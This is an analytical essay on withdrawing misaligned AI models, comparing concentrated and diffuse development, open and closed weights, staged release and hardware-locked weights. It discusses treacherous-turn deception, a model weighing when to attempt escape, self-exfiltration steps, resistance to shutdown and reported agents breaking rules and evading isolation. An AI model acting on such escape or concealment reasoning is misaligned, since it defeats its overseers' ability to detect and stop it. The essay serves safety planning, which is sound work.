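Developers rarely have equal market shares. If one has 60% and four others have 10% each, more than half of the instances are faulty whenever the largest developer's model is faulty. The chance of that is 10%, the same as with a single developer, but the chance that at least one model is faulty is still 41%. A few small rivals therefore add to the number of faults without making a widespread failure less likely, unless they take customers from the dominant developer.

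Some developers are also more careful than others. Suppose four of five equal-sized developers each have a 5% chance of producing a faulty model and the fifth has a 30% chance. The average is still 10%, and the chance of at least one faulty model is 43%, hardly different from before. But if only one of the five remained, the chance of a fault would be 5% with a careful developer and 30% with the careless one.

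With several developers, one careless developer can put everyone at risk whatever the others do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party determines the outcome. If each developer judges for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, the most optimistic one releases first. This matters most when one faulty model would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

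### Whether competition makes developers less careful

The comparison so far assumes that adding developers does not change how careful each one is. But a company worried about losing to a rival may spend less time on testing. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of the race to build powerful AI, the winner's level of safety determines the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a level of 0 makes disaster certain and a level of 1 makes it impossible. Each company's choice of level depends partly on its "enmity", or how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

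*To regulate or not* (2019) uses a different model, in which some teams always take precautions and others never do. A larger group is more likely to include at least one team that ignores safety, and that team then wins the race. Both models describe a race with one winner, whereas all five developers in the five-developer example have AI models in service. The race models are therefore a reason to expect a higher failure rate under competition, but they don't provide a figure for the example.

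Competition could make developers less careful, but with five equal developers, each one's chance of a fault would have to rise from 10% to nearly 25% before a widespread failure became as likely as it is with one developer. At that level, about a quarter of all instances would be faulty on average, and the chance of at least one faulty model would be about 76%. For harm that rises in proportion to use, even a small loss of care makes five developers worse than one, all else being equal.

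*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies and puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if they race and 5.8% if they follow a common rule. The 75% is an outside estimate that the paper takes as an input to its model. When the paper starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%, so the benefit falls from about 69 percentage points to 21. Surveys of AI researchers cited in the paper give still lower estimates, with medians of 5 to 10%. Both cases have three companies, so the improvement comes from the common rule and does not require a merger.

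Competition can also make developers more careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. A dominant developer whose customers have no alternative may have less reason to do any of this.

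### The debate over a single AGI project

Forethought, a research organisation, studied whether all western work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the work people do) should be combined in one project, looking at racing, the concentration of power and the theft of weights. Its best guess was that a single project would probably be harmful, mainly because it would give a few people too much power, but it was very unsure.

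Forethought concluded that centralising "wouldn't significantly reduce AI takeover risk". It expected a single American project to make China speed up, and thought governments could regulate competition between western companies without merging them. It put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many people's estimates, and acknowledged that it had not modelled how this risk compares with the danger of concentrated power. A reader who thinks misalignment is much more likely could accept most of Forethought's analysis and still prefer one project.

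#### Good and bad draws

A critic commenting on a copy of the post *Should there be just one western AGI project* compared each project to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. The critic argued that more projects mean more draws, and that one bad draw could be catastrophic because attacking humanity is easier than defending it. This danger is separate from the effect of racing, since it grows with the number of projects even if they are all equally careful. Using the critic's example of a 5% risk per project, five independent projects would have about a 23% chance of producing at least one misaligned AI.

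A co-author of the post replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right. One responsible company could find a method that others can use, or prove that ordinary training produces dangerous models. The critic doubted that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors. A co-author was also more worried about a misaligned AI with no rivals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

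The disagreement is largely about whether one good system can protect everyone or one bad system can harm everyone. One author gave the example of a project with a 40% chance of solving alignment. If five independent projects each have that chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is only about 1%. Having five projects is therefore much better than having one if a single success is enough, but much worse if a single failure is fatal. The author thought that one good project could protect the rest for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

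The same author, after becoming more worried about racing, later wrote that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. The earlier calculation partly supports this view even without racing. If each project has a 10% chance of failure, going from one project to two equal ones reduces the chance that most instances are faulty from 10% to 1%. Going from two to six reduces it only to about 0.1%, while the chance of at least one faulty model rises from 19% to 47%.

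#### What the debate leaves out

Neither Forethought's post nor these replies discuss how to recall a misaligned model that is already in service. The closest they come is two comments about stopping development. One commenter said that one project is easier to stop than many because fewer people have to agree, and an author accepted this. Another argued that a single project could more easily pause to investigate if its staff saw signs that a model was scheming, or hiding its real aims. A critic mentioned the GPT-4o rollback, but only as possible evidence that companies respond to customers, and still thought people would complain about misaligned models but keep using them.

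This omission affects one of Forethought's proposals. To limit the leading company's power, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. If one of those models proved misaligned, the company could no longer withdraw it on its own. Under Forethought's other suggestion, the company would have to sell cheap access to its models through an API, and it could still withdraw them on its own.

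Some later proposals include tools that could help with withdrawal. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) suggests giving all the founding countries access to "kill switches" for the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among these countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing control, but the switches could also stop a misaligned model, and the encryption could make it harder to restart. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds majority to deploy a model and does not mention withdrawing one.

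*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) comes closer to planning for a fault by calling for detailed response plans in case a project discovers an unacceptable risk or someone steals its weights. A project with such a plan could begin a withdrawal sooner, reducing W, but the plan would not affect D.

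## When the harm comes faster than any withdrawal

For a model that does nearly all its harm in a single event, what matters is whether people can stop it first. Let T be the number of days from the start of use to the irreversible harm. Withdrawal prevents that harm only if:

D + W < T

Use can start before public release, because AI companies run new models internally first. A model could therefore reach T before it has any customers.

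### The chance of acting in time

Nobody knows D in advance. Suppose that the chance of finding the fault, if it hasn't been found yet, is the same every day, and that finding it takes 30 days on average. D then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance of withdrawing the model in time is 1 − e^(−(T − W)/30). The table applies this formula to a closed developer that needs one day to withdraw its model. The last column is for the open model in the earlier worked case, whose fault takes 20 days on average to discover and whose holders take 10 days to act.

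| Days until the harm (T) | Closed model stopped in time | Open model stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18% | 0% |
| 30 | 62% | 63% |
| 90 | 95% | 98% |
| 365 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The open model's figures hold only if the harm requires most of the copies. If one copy is enough to cause it, the figures fall to zero unless every holder stops.

When T is a week, a faster withdrawal hardly helps. A developer that could stop every copy instantly would raise its chance from 18% to only 21%, whereas halving the average time to discovery would raise it to 33%.

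A widely used model may also reach T sooner. Suppose the harm depends on a rare combination of circumstances, such as an agent with an unusual task and unusually broad permissions. Five times as many instances would meet that combination five times as often, but they would also reveal the fault five times as fast. If D and T both follow exponential distributions, with averages D̄ and T̄, the chance of acting in time is:

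e^(−W/T̄) × T̄ ÷ (T̄ + D̄)

Suppose a fault in a dominant developer's model takes an average of 30 days to be discovered and 100 days to cause harm, while for a rival with a fifth of the use the averages are 150 and 500 days. In both cases, discovery comes before the harm about 77% of the time. If withdrawal takes a day, the two developers have almost the same chance of acting in time. If it takes 30 days, the dominant developer's chance falls to 57% and the rival's only to 72%, because the dominant developer tends to have less time between discovery and harm.

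All these figures depend on the fault showing itself at a steady rate. A model that conceals its aims would break that assumption.

### The treacherous turn

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI behaves well until people can no longer stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, a short explanation on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that a weak AI does better by cooperating, because its operators can shut it down or change its goals. Once it is strong enough to resist them, it can get more of what it wants by force, so it attacks without any change in its aims. Until then, its operators see it become more helpful as it becomes more capable, which encourages them to give it more to do.

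Good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is not hiding misalignment. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has an 80% chance of being sound, a 10% chance of being misaligned in a way that tests will reveal, and a 10% chance of being misaligned and hiding it. If the model passes every test, the chance that it is sound rises to 89%. Neither further tests of its behaviour nor a year in service without incident can raise that figure, because a sound model and one hiding its misalignment would behave alike.

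Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a fuller case in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that some faults will not appear until a model is already dangerous. A model cannot really choose to overpower its developers until it could succeed, so tests on weaker models can only imitate that situation. A fault that developers have patched in a weaker model may also return in a stronger one.

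He then argues that a sufficiently capable model would leave people no time to respond. In his example, the model orders proteins from laboratories by email and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He concludes that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because they can learn from the failures of weaker models but nobody would survive this one.

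Yudkowsky also expects such a model to resist withdrawal, since being switched off would make almost any goal harder to achieve. Researchers at MIRI tried and failed to define an agent that would accept being switched off but would not try to cause its own shutdown.

If he is right, being able to recall a model is no help against the worst failures, whoever holds the weights, because discovery comes at T or later and D + W is therefore always too long. It would still help against any model too weak to win such a conflict, which on his account includes every model that developers can safely learn from. The microscopic machines are speculative, but the argument works with any attack that people could not reverse.

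### Whether weaker models would give warning

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that there was a good chance of an abrupt "coup" by AI systems, with little opportunity to resist, and that there might be no clear warning beforehand. But he considered it very unlikely that catastrophe would unfold rapidly from a single failure with nothing comparable before it.

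His main reason is that abilities grow gradually. Before any model can design Yudkowsky's machines, slightly weaker models will have done slightly less impressive things. A model could not easily hide its abilities while it waited, because developers train models to do impressive work and training would weed out those that held back. He also accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that developers have only one chance with the first model able to destroy them, which may be true, with the claim that they can't learn much from earlier experiments. He thinks they can learn a great deal, for example by deliberately producing deception in models too weak to do much harm and studying it there.

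The point about training concerns hidden abilities, but a model might show all its abilities while hiding its aims. Christiano himself had observed three years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019), that a model seeking influence would do well in training, because good performance is a way of gaining influence. Developers might therefore know that a model could carry out an attack but not whether it would.

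Gradual progress might also end in a sudden jump to superintelligence. A comment published with *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests this could happen after steady improvement produces a system that can do research by itself. To benefit from the warning, developers would have to stop at the first such system, which the commenter thought might be difficult.

Events in 2026 give Christiano's side some support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules well before they could have prevented anyone from switching them off, and OpenAI tightened its security afterwards. But OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to recognise that its own agents were involved, so such a warning can still come too late to stop the incident that produces it. Models that misbehave early may also be the ones that are bad at hiding their misalignment, in which case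 their failures are little evidence about models that hide it well.

In 2019 Christiano worried that warnings might be too small. If developers fix minor failures quickly, a medium-sized one may never happen, and without one, governments may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions.

### Plans that fail and plans that wait

A model that tries to escape control may fail partway. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 35% chance. A failed attempt can expose the model, which gives its developer a reason to withdraw it while withdrawal is still possible.

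How much this helps depends on whether anyone notices. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that people detect a failed one and stop the model. If the model can try again after each undetected failure, the chance that it eventually succeeds is:

s ÷ [s + (1 − s)d]

If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt and people detect half of its failures, it eventually succeeds about 10% of the time. If they detect only one failure in 20, it succeeds about 51% of the time.

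A model that expects its developer to replace it also must choose between acting soon and waiting. Suppose an attempt now has a 5% chance of success and an attempt next year would have a 60% chance. If the model has a 50% chance of remaining in service until then, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it should wait. If it has only a 5% chance of remaining, waiting gives it a 3% chance, so it should act now. Frequent replacement could therefore provoke weak attempts that are likely to fail and serve as warnings. But more models would make attempts, and some might succeed.

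A misaligned model might wait in the hope that its successor will share its aims, but it would have to know how to pass them on. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a model that decides waiting is too risky and flees instead. The post credits Kokotajlo and colleagues' argument that an early misaligned AI would need to solve the alignment problem secretly for its own purposes. If alignment is hard for people, it may be hard for the model too, which is a reason to expect some models to act early.

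These calculations assume that the model plans carefully and has stable aims. Current misaligned models may be much less consistent, and may break rules on impulse when a task is hard.

### How a closed model could put itself beyond recall

A closed developer can no longer recall a model once a working copy of the weights is outside its control. A thief could take the weights, or a model with access to the developer's machines might copy itself. The model would have to reach the weights, send them to machines outside the company, obtain enough hardware to run them, and keep the new copy working, all without being noticed. Sending a two-terabyte file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take only about four and a half hours.

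The developer could still shut down every instance on its own machines and those of its hosts, but the escaped copy would keep running. That copy would be harder to deal with than an open model in one respect, because a warning may persuade a company to stop using an open model but does nothing about a copy with no human operator. Publishing weights makes escape easier, since the model, or another agent acting for it, can download the file and then needs only hardware to run it.

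The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate steps of self-replication in simplified settings. By 2025 leading models could do many of these steps, but the institute had not shown that any model could complete the whole process against real defences. Newer models are more capable, so those results are a poor guide to what models can do now. Getting into other people's machines no longer looks like much of an obstacle, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Hardware may be a greater obstacle, because a large model needs several expensive processors working together, and their owner may notice that they are in use.

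Once copies can make more copies, stopping most of them achieves much less. If their number doubled every three days, destroying 99% of them would set the model back by fewer than seven doublings, or about 20 days. Responders would have to find and destroy copies faster than the model could add them, and continue until none remained.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, list autonomous replication, deception and self-preservation among the warning signs researchers have found in advanced models. They caution that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials might lose time deciding whether they had an emergency.

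### What governments could do once copies have spread

Vermeer (2025) examined this situation for the research institute RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed that copies of a hostile AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened a catastrophe. He considered three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

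The most destructive way to disable copies of the model is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage is hard to predict, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. The pulses could also destroy the power and communications that people would need to deal with any surviving copies.

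A second measure is to shut down the internet, which would stop copies from spreading or coordinating, but no one can do this with a single action. One method is to disable the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run its 13 root servers. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another method is to make the large backbone companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but many of them are outside the United States.

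Cutting physical connections would be more thorough. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in service or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though private links and satellites would remain. All these methods would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the copies without the internet, and hospitals, banks and power companies would have to operate without it too.

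The remaining option is to use other AI systems. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the hostile AI. This second kind would have a hardware advantage, because governments could give it whole data centres while the hostile AI had to steal its computing power. But it might be too limited to win if humans controlled it tightly, and with more freedom it might become a second uncontrolled AI. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the alternatives but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable.

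Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and thinks they would probably be better wherever officials could identify the targets. His conclusion therefore applies to copies that have spread widely and gives little reason to doubt that developers could stop a model running on their own machines.

Before withdrawing a model, officials would have to know that AI was causing the harm. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only after about a week of game time. The designers chose that delay, so it is not an estimate, but a delay of that length would use up all of T in the shortest case in the table.

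### Whether other models could resist

If withdrawal comes too late, a world with several developers might still have aligned AI systems that can fight back, while a world that depends on one model might have none. This argument for diffusion does not depend on anyone being able to withdraw a model.

Christiano expects this kind of help from sound AI systems, which could speed up alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow. For example, if sound systems have already found and repaired weaknesses in common software, a hostile model has fewer machines to break into. He also thinks developers can train models to check one another by rewarding those that find convincing objections to others' proposals.

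Yudkowsky thinks very capable AIs would cooperate with each other and leave people out. In one of his examples, a model designs a machine and a second model, with different aims, checks the design. The designer could include something that benefits both models, and the checker would then approve it. He expects such systems to be able to examine each other's code and make agreements that people could neither join nor verify.

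Christiano replies that early systems will be too messy for this and will have to judge one another by behaviour, much as people do. He thinks it matters whether training has produced a good checker, whatever the checker might want. His reply is more convincing for the first models developers will have than for the superintelligences Yudkowsky has in mind. Even if he is right, models could still cooperate in simpler ways. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face without any elaborate agreement, although most of the attackers were copies of a different model.

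Resistance also depends on the rivals not having the same fault. If five equal developers each have a 10% chance of producing a faulty model, their faults are independent, and one model is faulty, then at least one of the other four is almost certainly sound. If there is instead a 50% chance that the five are linked, so that all are faulty or all are sound, the chance of finding a sound rival falls to about 50%. Shared training methods may link faults in this way, so rivals can offer far less protection than their number suggests.

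A sound rival would also need to be nearly as capable as the attacker, have enough hardware, and already have permission to defend the systems at risk. A hospital can't give a new model access to its network in the middle of an attack and expect it to work immediately. Open models are at a disadvantage if they are several months behind, but defenders could run them without depending on the company whose model had gone wrong. A customer that relies on the dominant model for its security would lose that protection when the developer withdrew it.

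Some harms are also much easier to cause than to prevent. If a model can release a new disease, several equally capable models may be unable to stop it spreading in time. Computer security is more hopeful, since defenders can repair software before anyone attacks it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that if people could reliably stop a superintelligence from doing harm, even open models would no longer threaten human survival. Recall and the choice between open and closed weights would then matter much less, but nobody has yet shown that such a defence is possible.

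### Harm with no moment of alarm

Some harm may be too gradual for anyone to call for a withdrawal. Christiano described this in 2019 as the world "going out with a whimper". AI systems are good at pursuing measurable goals, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, but these goals are only substitutes for what people want. A police force could reduce reported crime by preventing crime, but also by discouraging complaints or hiding failures. As automated systems get better at meeting such targets, the figures become a less reliable sign that anything has improved.

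At first people notice such problems and correct them. Later the systems become too complex for unaided judgement, so people use AI to supervise them, and that AI also pursues measurable goals. Christiano thinks there may be no "discrete point" at which most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many will be getting richer, and experts will legitimately disagree about whether the result is good. D then has no definite value, because people don't recognize the problem at any single moment.

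W can also grow while people wait. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to remove them. A developer might still be technically able to switch off its own model, but doing so could halt food deliveries, hospitals and banks.

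A developer could make a defensible choice every year and still end up in this position. Suppose, using invented figures, that withdrawing a model would cost $1 billion in the first year, that the model does $200 million of harm that year, and that both figures double annually as people come to depend on it. Each year, withdrawal would cost five times as much as the harm expected that year, so a developer that looks only one year ahead never withdraws. After five years the harm totals $6.2 billion, more than six times what withdrawal would have cost at the start.

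Keeping the weights with one developer doesn't solve this problem, because the hard part is deciding to withdraw the model. It might make the problem easier to see. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, agreed with a questioner that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and each gets more human attention. Diffusion has a different advantage, because some organisations will use other models or none. If schools that use one model gradually do worse than schools that don't, researchers can compare the two groups, which they couldn't do if every school used it. But competition may remove the comparison. Christiano expects countries that restrain their AI to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily, and companies could face the same pressure.

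Slow dependence can also end in sudden failure. In the second part of his 2019 essay, Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as institutions can punish them. Their incentives change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then disrupt a few systems, whose failures would disrupt others. People would then have the strongest reason to withdraw the systems, but they would also be least able to manage without them.

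## Means of limiting the damage under each arrangement

Withdrawal cannot undo irreversible harm, so the most useful measures reduce N, the number of instances running before discovery, or lead to earlier discovery. A closed developer can do much of this by itself, but for open weights many of the measures need help from hosts, model hubs or chip makers.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can give a new model to 1% of its users, look for faults, and then expand access in steps, which keeps N low in the early weeks. Suppose a model will eventually have 100,000 instances and has a fault that takes 30 days to discover. If everyone gets the model on the first day, the instances run for a combined 3 million days before discovery. If only 1% of them run for the first 14 days and 10% for the next 14, the total is 354,000 days, or about 12% as much. If the fault takes 90 days to discover,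 the same schedule only reduces the total to about 71% of what it would have been, because everyone has the model from day 29.

These figures assume that a smaller release does not delay discovery. If people notice a fault only after it has caused 1,000 incidents, a gradual release mostly spreads the same incidents over a longer period, though fewer instances are running while staff investigate. Developers therefore gain most from a gradual release if they test the model hard in the early stages and don't just wait for complaints.

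Even a very short first stage of a release can limit the damage from an obvious fault. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to one machine in a hundred for the first 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The same principle applies inside a company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Its imaginary developer runs light tests before it gives more teams access to a model, gives the model new tools, or relies on it for important internal work.

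### Limits on agents

A cap on simultaneous agents lowers N while it is in place. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest limiting how many users one instance deals with and restricting a model's ability to set itself new tasks. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a company with a long record of safe use raises the number of prompts it accepts per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and people soon use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. A developer should therefore treat raising a cap much like releasing a new model.

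Limiting how many agents can communicate with each other may reduce harm more than limiting how many there are. If harm grows with the square of the number in contact, halving a population of 30,000 agents cuts the potential harm to a quarter, while splitting it into 300 isolated groups of 100 cuts the harm to a three-hundredth. This requires the isolation to work, and OpenAI's test agents found a way to exchange messages despite being isolated. Caps on the number of agents also make customers wait and reduce the developer's sales.

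### A fallback model of different origin

A tested replacement shortens W, because a developer can act sooner if its customers have an alternative. It also reduces the harm that continues after withdrawal, provided it lacks the original fault. O'Brien and colleagues include ordinary software and human staff among the possible fallbacks. Using these avoids the risk that an earlier version of the model shares the fault.

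A fallback model from a different company may still have the same origin as the main model, as the nearly identical errors of Google's and Writer's models showed. A customer should ask what base model and training data the fallback came from, and test it on the kinds of jobs where the main model has failed. Although it would mean paying two suppliers, the customer could also send the fallback a small share of its daily work, so that the first real trial doesn't come in an emergency.

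A shortage of spare capacity is less of an obstacle if customers agree on an order of priority. If rivals can take on only a fifteenth of the displaced work, as in the earlier example, that could still be enough for every hospital and power company while other customers wait. For some uses no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, where it may be safer to limit the model's role from the start.

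### Advance agreements and current frameworks

Agreements with customers and cloud partners also shorten W. O'Brien and colleagues propose contracts that include fallback plans and require customers to accept corrections. They also discuss sharing the authority to order a withdrawal, citing Toyota's "andon cord", which lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause. Sharing this authority makes delay less likely but false alarms more likely.

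There is some evidence that preparation helps. O'Brien and colleagues report that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said preparation had played a key part in reducing bureaucracy when the company fixed its Bing chatbot after complaints.

In METR's example framework, the developer monitors its models in service, prepares for serious incidents, and repeats the full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A six-monthly review might catch a fault that develops slowly, but it would come far too late for most of the faults described earlier. METR says it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for critical alarms is much more specific about time, but it covers internal work, not the service customers use.

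The example framework requires strict security for a model's weights only if no open-weight model is more capable. This condition is reasonable for limiting misuse, since a thief would gain little when a better model is openly available, but it is less reasonable for misalignment. A stolen copy of a misaligned model would still be misaligned, however capable other models are, and the developer couldn't withdraw it.

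### Hosted access before publication

A developer that intends to publish its weights can also release the model gradually, as long as it runs every copy itself until then. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes starting with limited access through an API, then giving the public monitored access. Customers may also fine-tune the model on the company's machines before anyone can download it. The company does not promise to publish every model. If it discovers a fault before publication, it can stop every copy, so r can be zero.

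Hosted fine-tuning is particularly useful against misalignment because the developer can see which kinds of training make the model misbehave before people repeat them on machines it does not control. Thinking Machines also suggests letting vetted safety researchers study the weights directly, which would preserve some of the advantage that openness has in finding problems sooner. However, the plan mainly addresses misuse and does not specify what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage. The company did have an outside group, Apollo Research, test its own open-weight Inkling models for scheming and sabotage.

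Z.ai, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, delayed a release in this way in August 2026. It held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model during that time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

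Two weeks is a short time in which to find misalignment. If the daily chance of discovery is constant, as assumed earlier, and discovery takes 30 days on average, a two-week hosted period has a 37% chance of revealing the fault, a 60-day period 86%, and a 90-day period 95%. A few partners looking for hacking abilities would probably be less likely to find other kinds of fault, and a model that hides its aims might go undetected however long the period lasted. A 90-day wait would also hurt developers whose models are already some months behind the best closed ones.

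### Hosts, hubs and cloud companies

Once the weights are public, an agreement among hosts could reduce both W and r. The hosts would have to agree on how to identify the model, who can issue a warning, how soon they must act, and what they will offer customers instead.

Recruiting more hosts would shorten the running time more than making the existing members faster. In the earlier worked case, the open model had a running time of 103 days, of which 10 came from the members' delay (W) and 73 from the fifth of the copies that remained (r). Cutting W from 10 days to two would save eight days, whereas halving r would save about 36.

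Warnings on model hubs take very little effort. A hub could put one on the model's page and on every copy it can identify, and its download software could repeat the warning each time a program loads the model. This would reach people who never read the developer's announcements, such as users of the unofficial copy of WizardLM-2. Tse and colleagues admit that, with some effort, people can defeat the techniques for tracing derivatives, but that matters less when the problem is misalignment, because most makers of derivatives have no reason to hide a model's origin.

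Cloud companies could stop copies of the model running on machines they rent out. O'Brien and colleagues think that providers of computing power may have unique leverage over monitoring and shutdown. But a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, and finding out could require inspecting the customer's private data. Shutting down the whole machine would also stop everything else the customer runs on it.

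In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that an American ban on a dangerous open model could be effective because it would reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He sees offshore companies as the main gap and wants an agreement with China to close it. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate companies. This objection is serious for a ban aimed at misuse but weaker for a ban on a misaligned model, because most of those the ban needs to reach are legitimate companies.

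### Weights that run only on licensed hardware

A developer could keep some ability to recall a model after distributing its weights by encrypting them so that only chips with a valid key can run it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways of tying weights to hardware. The chip can decrypt them inside an enclave, a protected area that other software cannot read. The weights can depend on tiny physical differences that make each chip unique. The manufacturer can also build the weights permanently into the silicon, but then removing a faulty model would mean replacing the chip.

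*Tessera* (2026) sets out the most concrete design, for devices outside data centres. Each chip has a private key that no software can read and a public key that anyone can use to encrypt data for it. The system then works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key made for that model.
2. It encrypts the model's key for each authorised chip, using the chip's public key.
3. The chip's enclave recovers the model's key and passes it to a decryption unit between the memory and the AI processor.
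4. The unit decrypts the weights on their way to the processor, and a hardware barrier keeps the device's main software from reading them.

Encryption would allow a recall only if the keys expired, because an authorised chip could otherwise keep using its key indefinitely. If each licence lasted 30 days and renewal dates were evenly spread, half of the copies would stop within 15 days of the last renewal and all of them within 30. Shorter licences would make r fall faster, but a fault in the licensing service would also interrupt sound models sooner.

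The technology is immature, although some of the parts exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that Nvidia's H100 chips already have enclaves, but using them for training requires large changes to infrastructure and makes debugging harder. *Tessera* is a reference design, and Tse and colleagues report that nobody has demonstrated cryptographic or hardware controls on open weights at the scale of a frontier model. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* explored tying models to particular hardware in 2024, although *Separating Intelligence from Inference* presented hardware-bound licensing as a new idea in August 2026.

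A single leak could defeat a scheme that relies on keeping models on secure hardware. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that such hardware offers no protection once a model has left it, and proposes changing the model itself so that it gives useless answers without an access key. *LLA* (2025) combines this approach with small changes to the chip. Even with these measures, anyone who extracted a working copy could publish it.

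If locking the weights stops holders from reading or freely retraining them, holders also lose many of the methods that might have helped them find the fault, so D may rise as r falls.

### Training that resists tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to build a safeguard into the weights so that later training cannot easily remove it. This limits what a model can do but gives nobody a way to stop the model. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the most successful example so far.

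The researchers wanted models that knew little about biological weapons. They used an existing model to list suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents, then searched the training data for those terms. Over 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in. A small classifier could then check the rest and remove those that looked dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training documents.

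Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Those trained on filtered data did much worse on tests of the targeted biology but no worse on unrelated tasks. As described earlier, they also resisted retraining, on up to 300 million tokens of the excluded material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied by a prompt or search tool, and none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who combined such information with further training.

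Filtering out dangerous knowledge does not correct misaligned aims. A model without knowledge of viruses can still flatter its users, disable tests or conceal its aims. Filtering also leaves W and r unchanged, because every downloaded copy keeps running. It might increase T if a misaligned model had to acquire the missing knowledge before it could cause a catastrophe. If developers could make a model's behaviour as hard to change as its knowledge, holders would find it harder to train away any fault they discovered.

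### What each arrangement can gain

The table applies some of these measures to the earlier worked case and compares the resulting running times.

| Arrangement | Assumed change | Running time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, released to everyone at once | None | 31 |
| Closed, released gradually | 1% of instances for 14 days, 10% for the next 14 | 4.5 |
| Open, published at once | None | 103 |
| Open, with a host agreement and hub warnings | W falls from 10 days to 5 and r from 0.2 to 0.1 | 61.5 |
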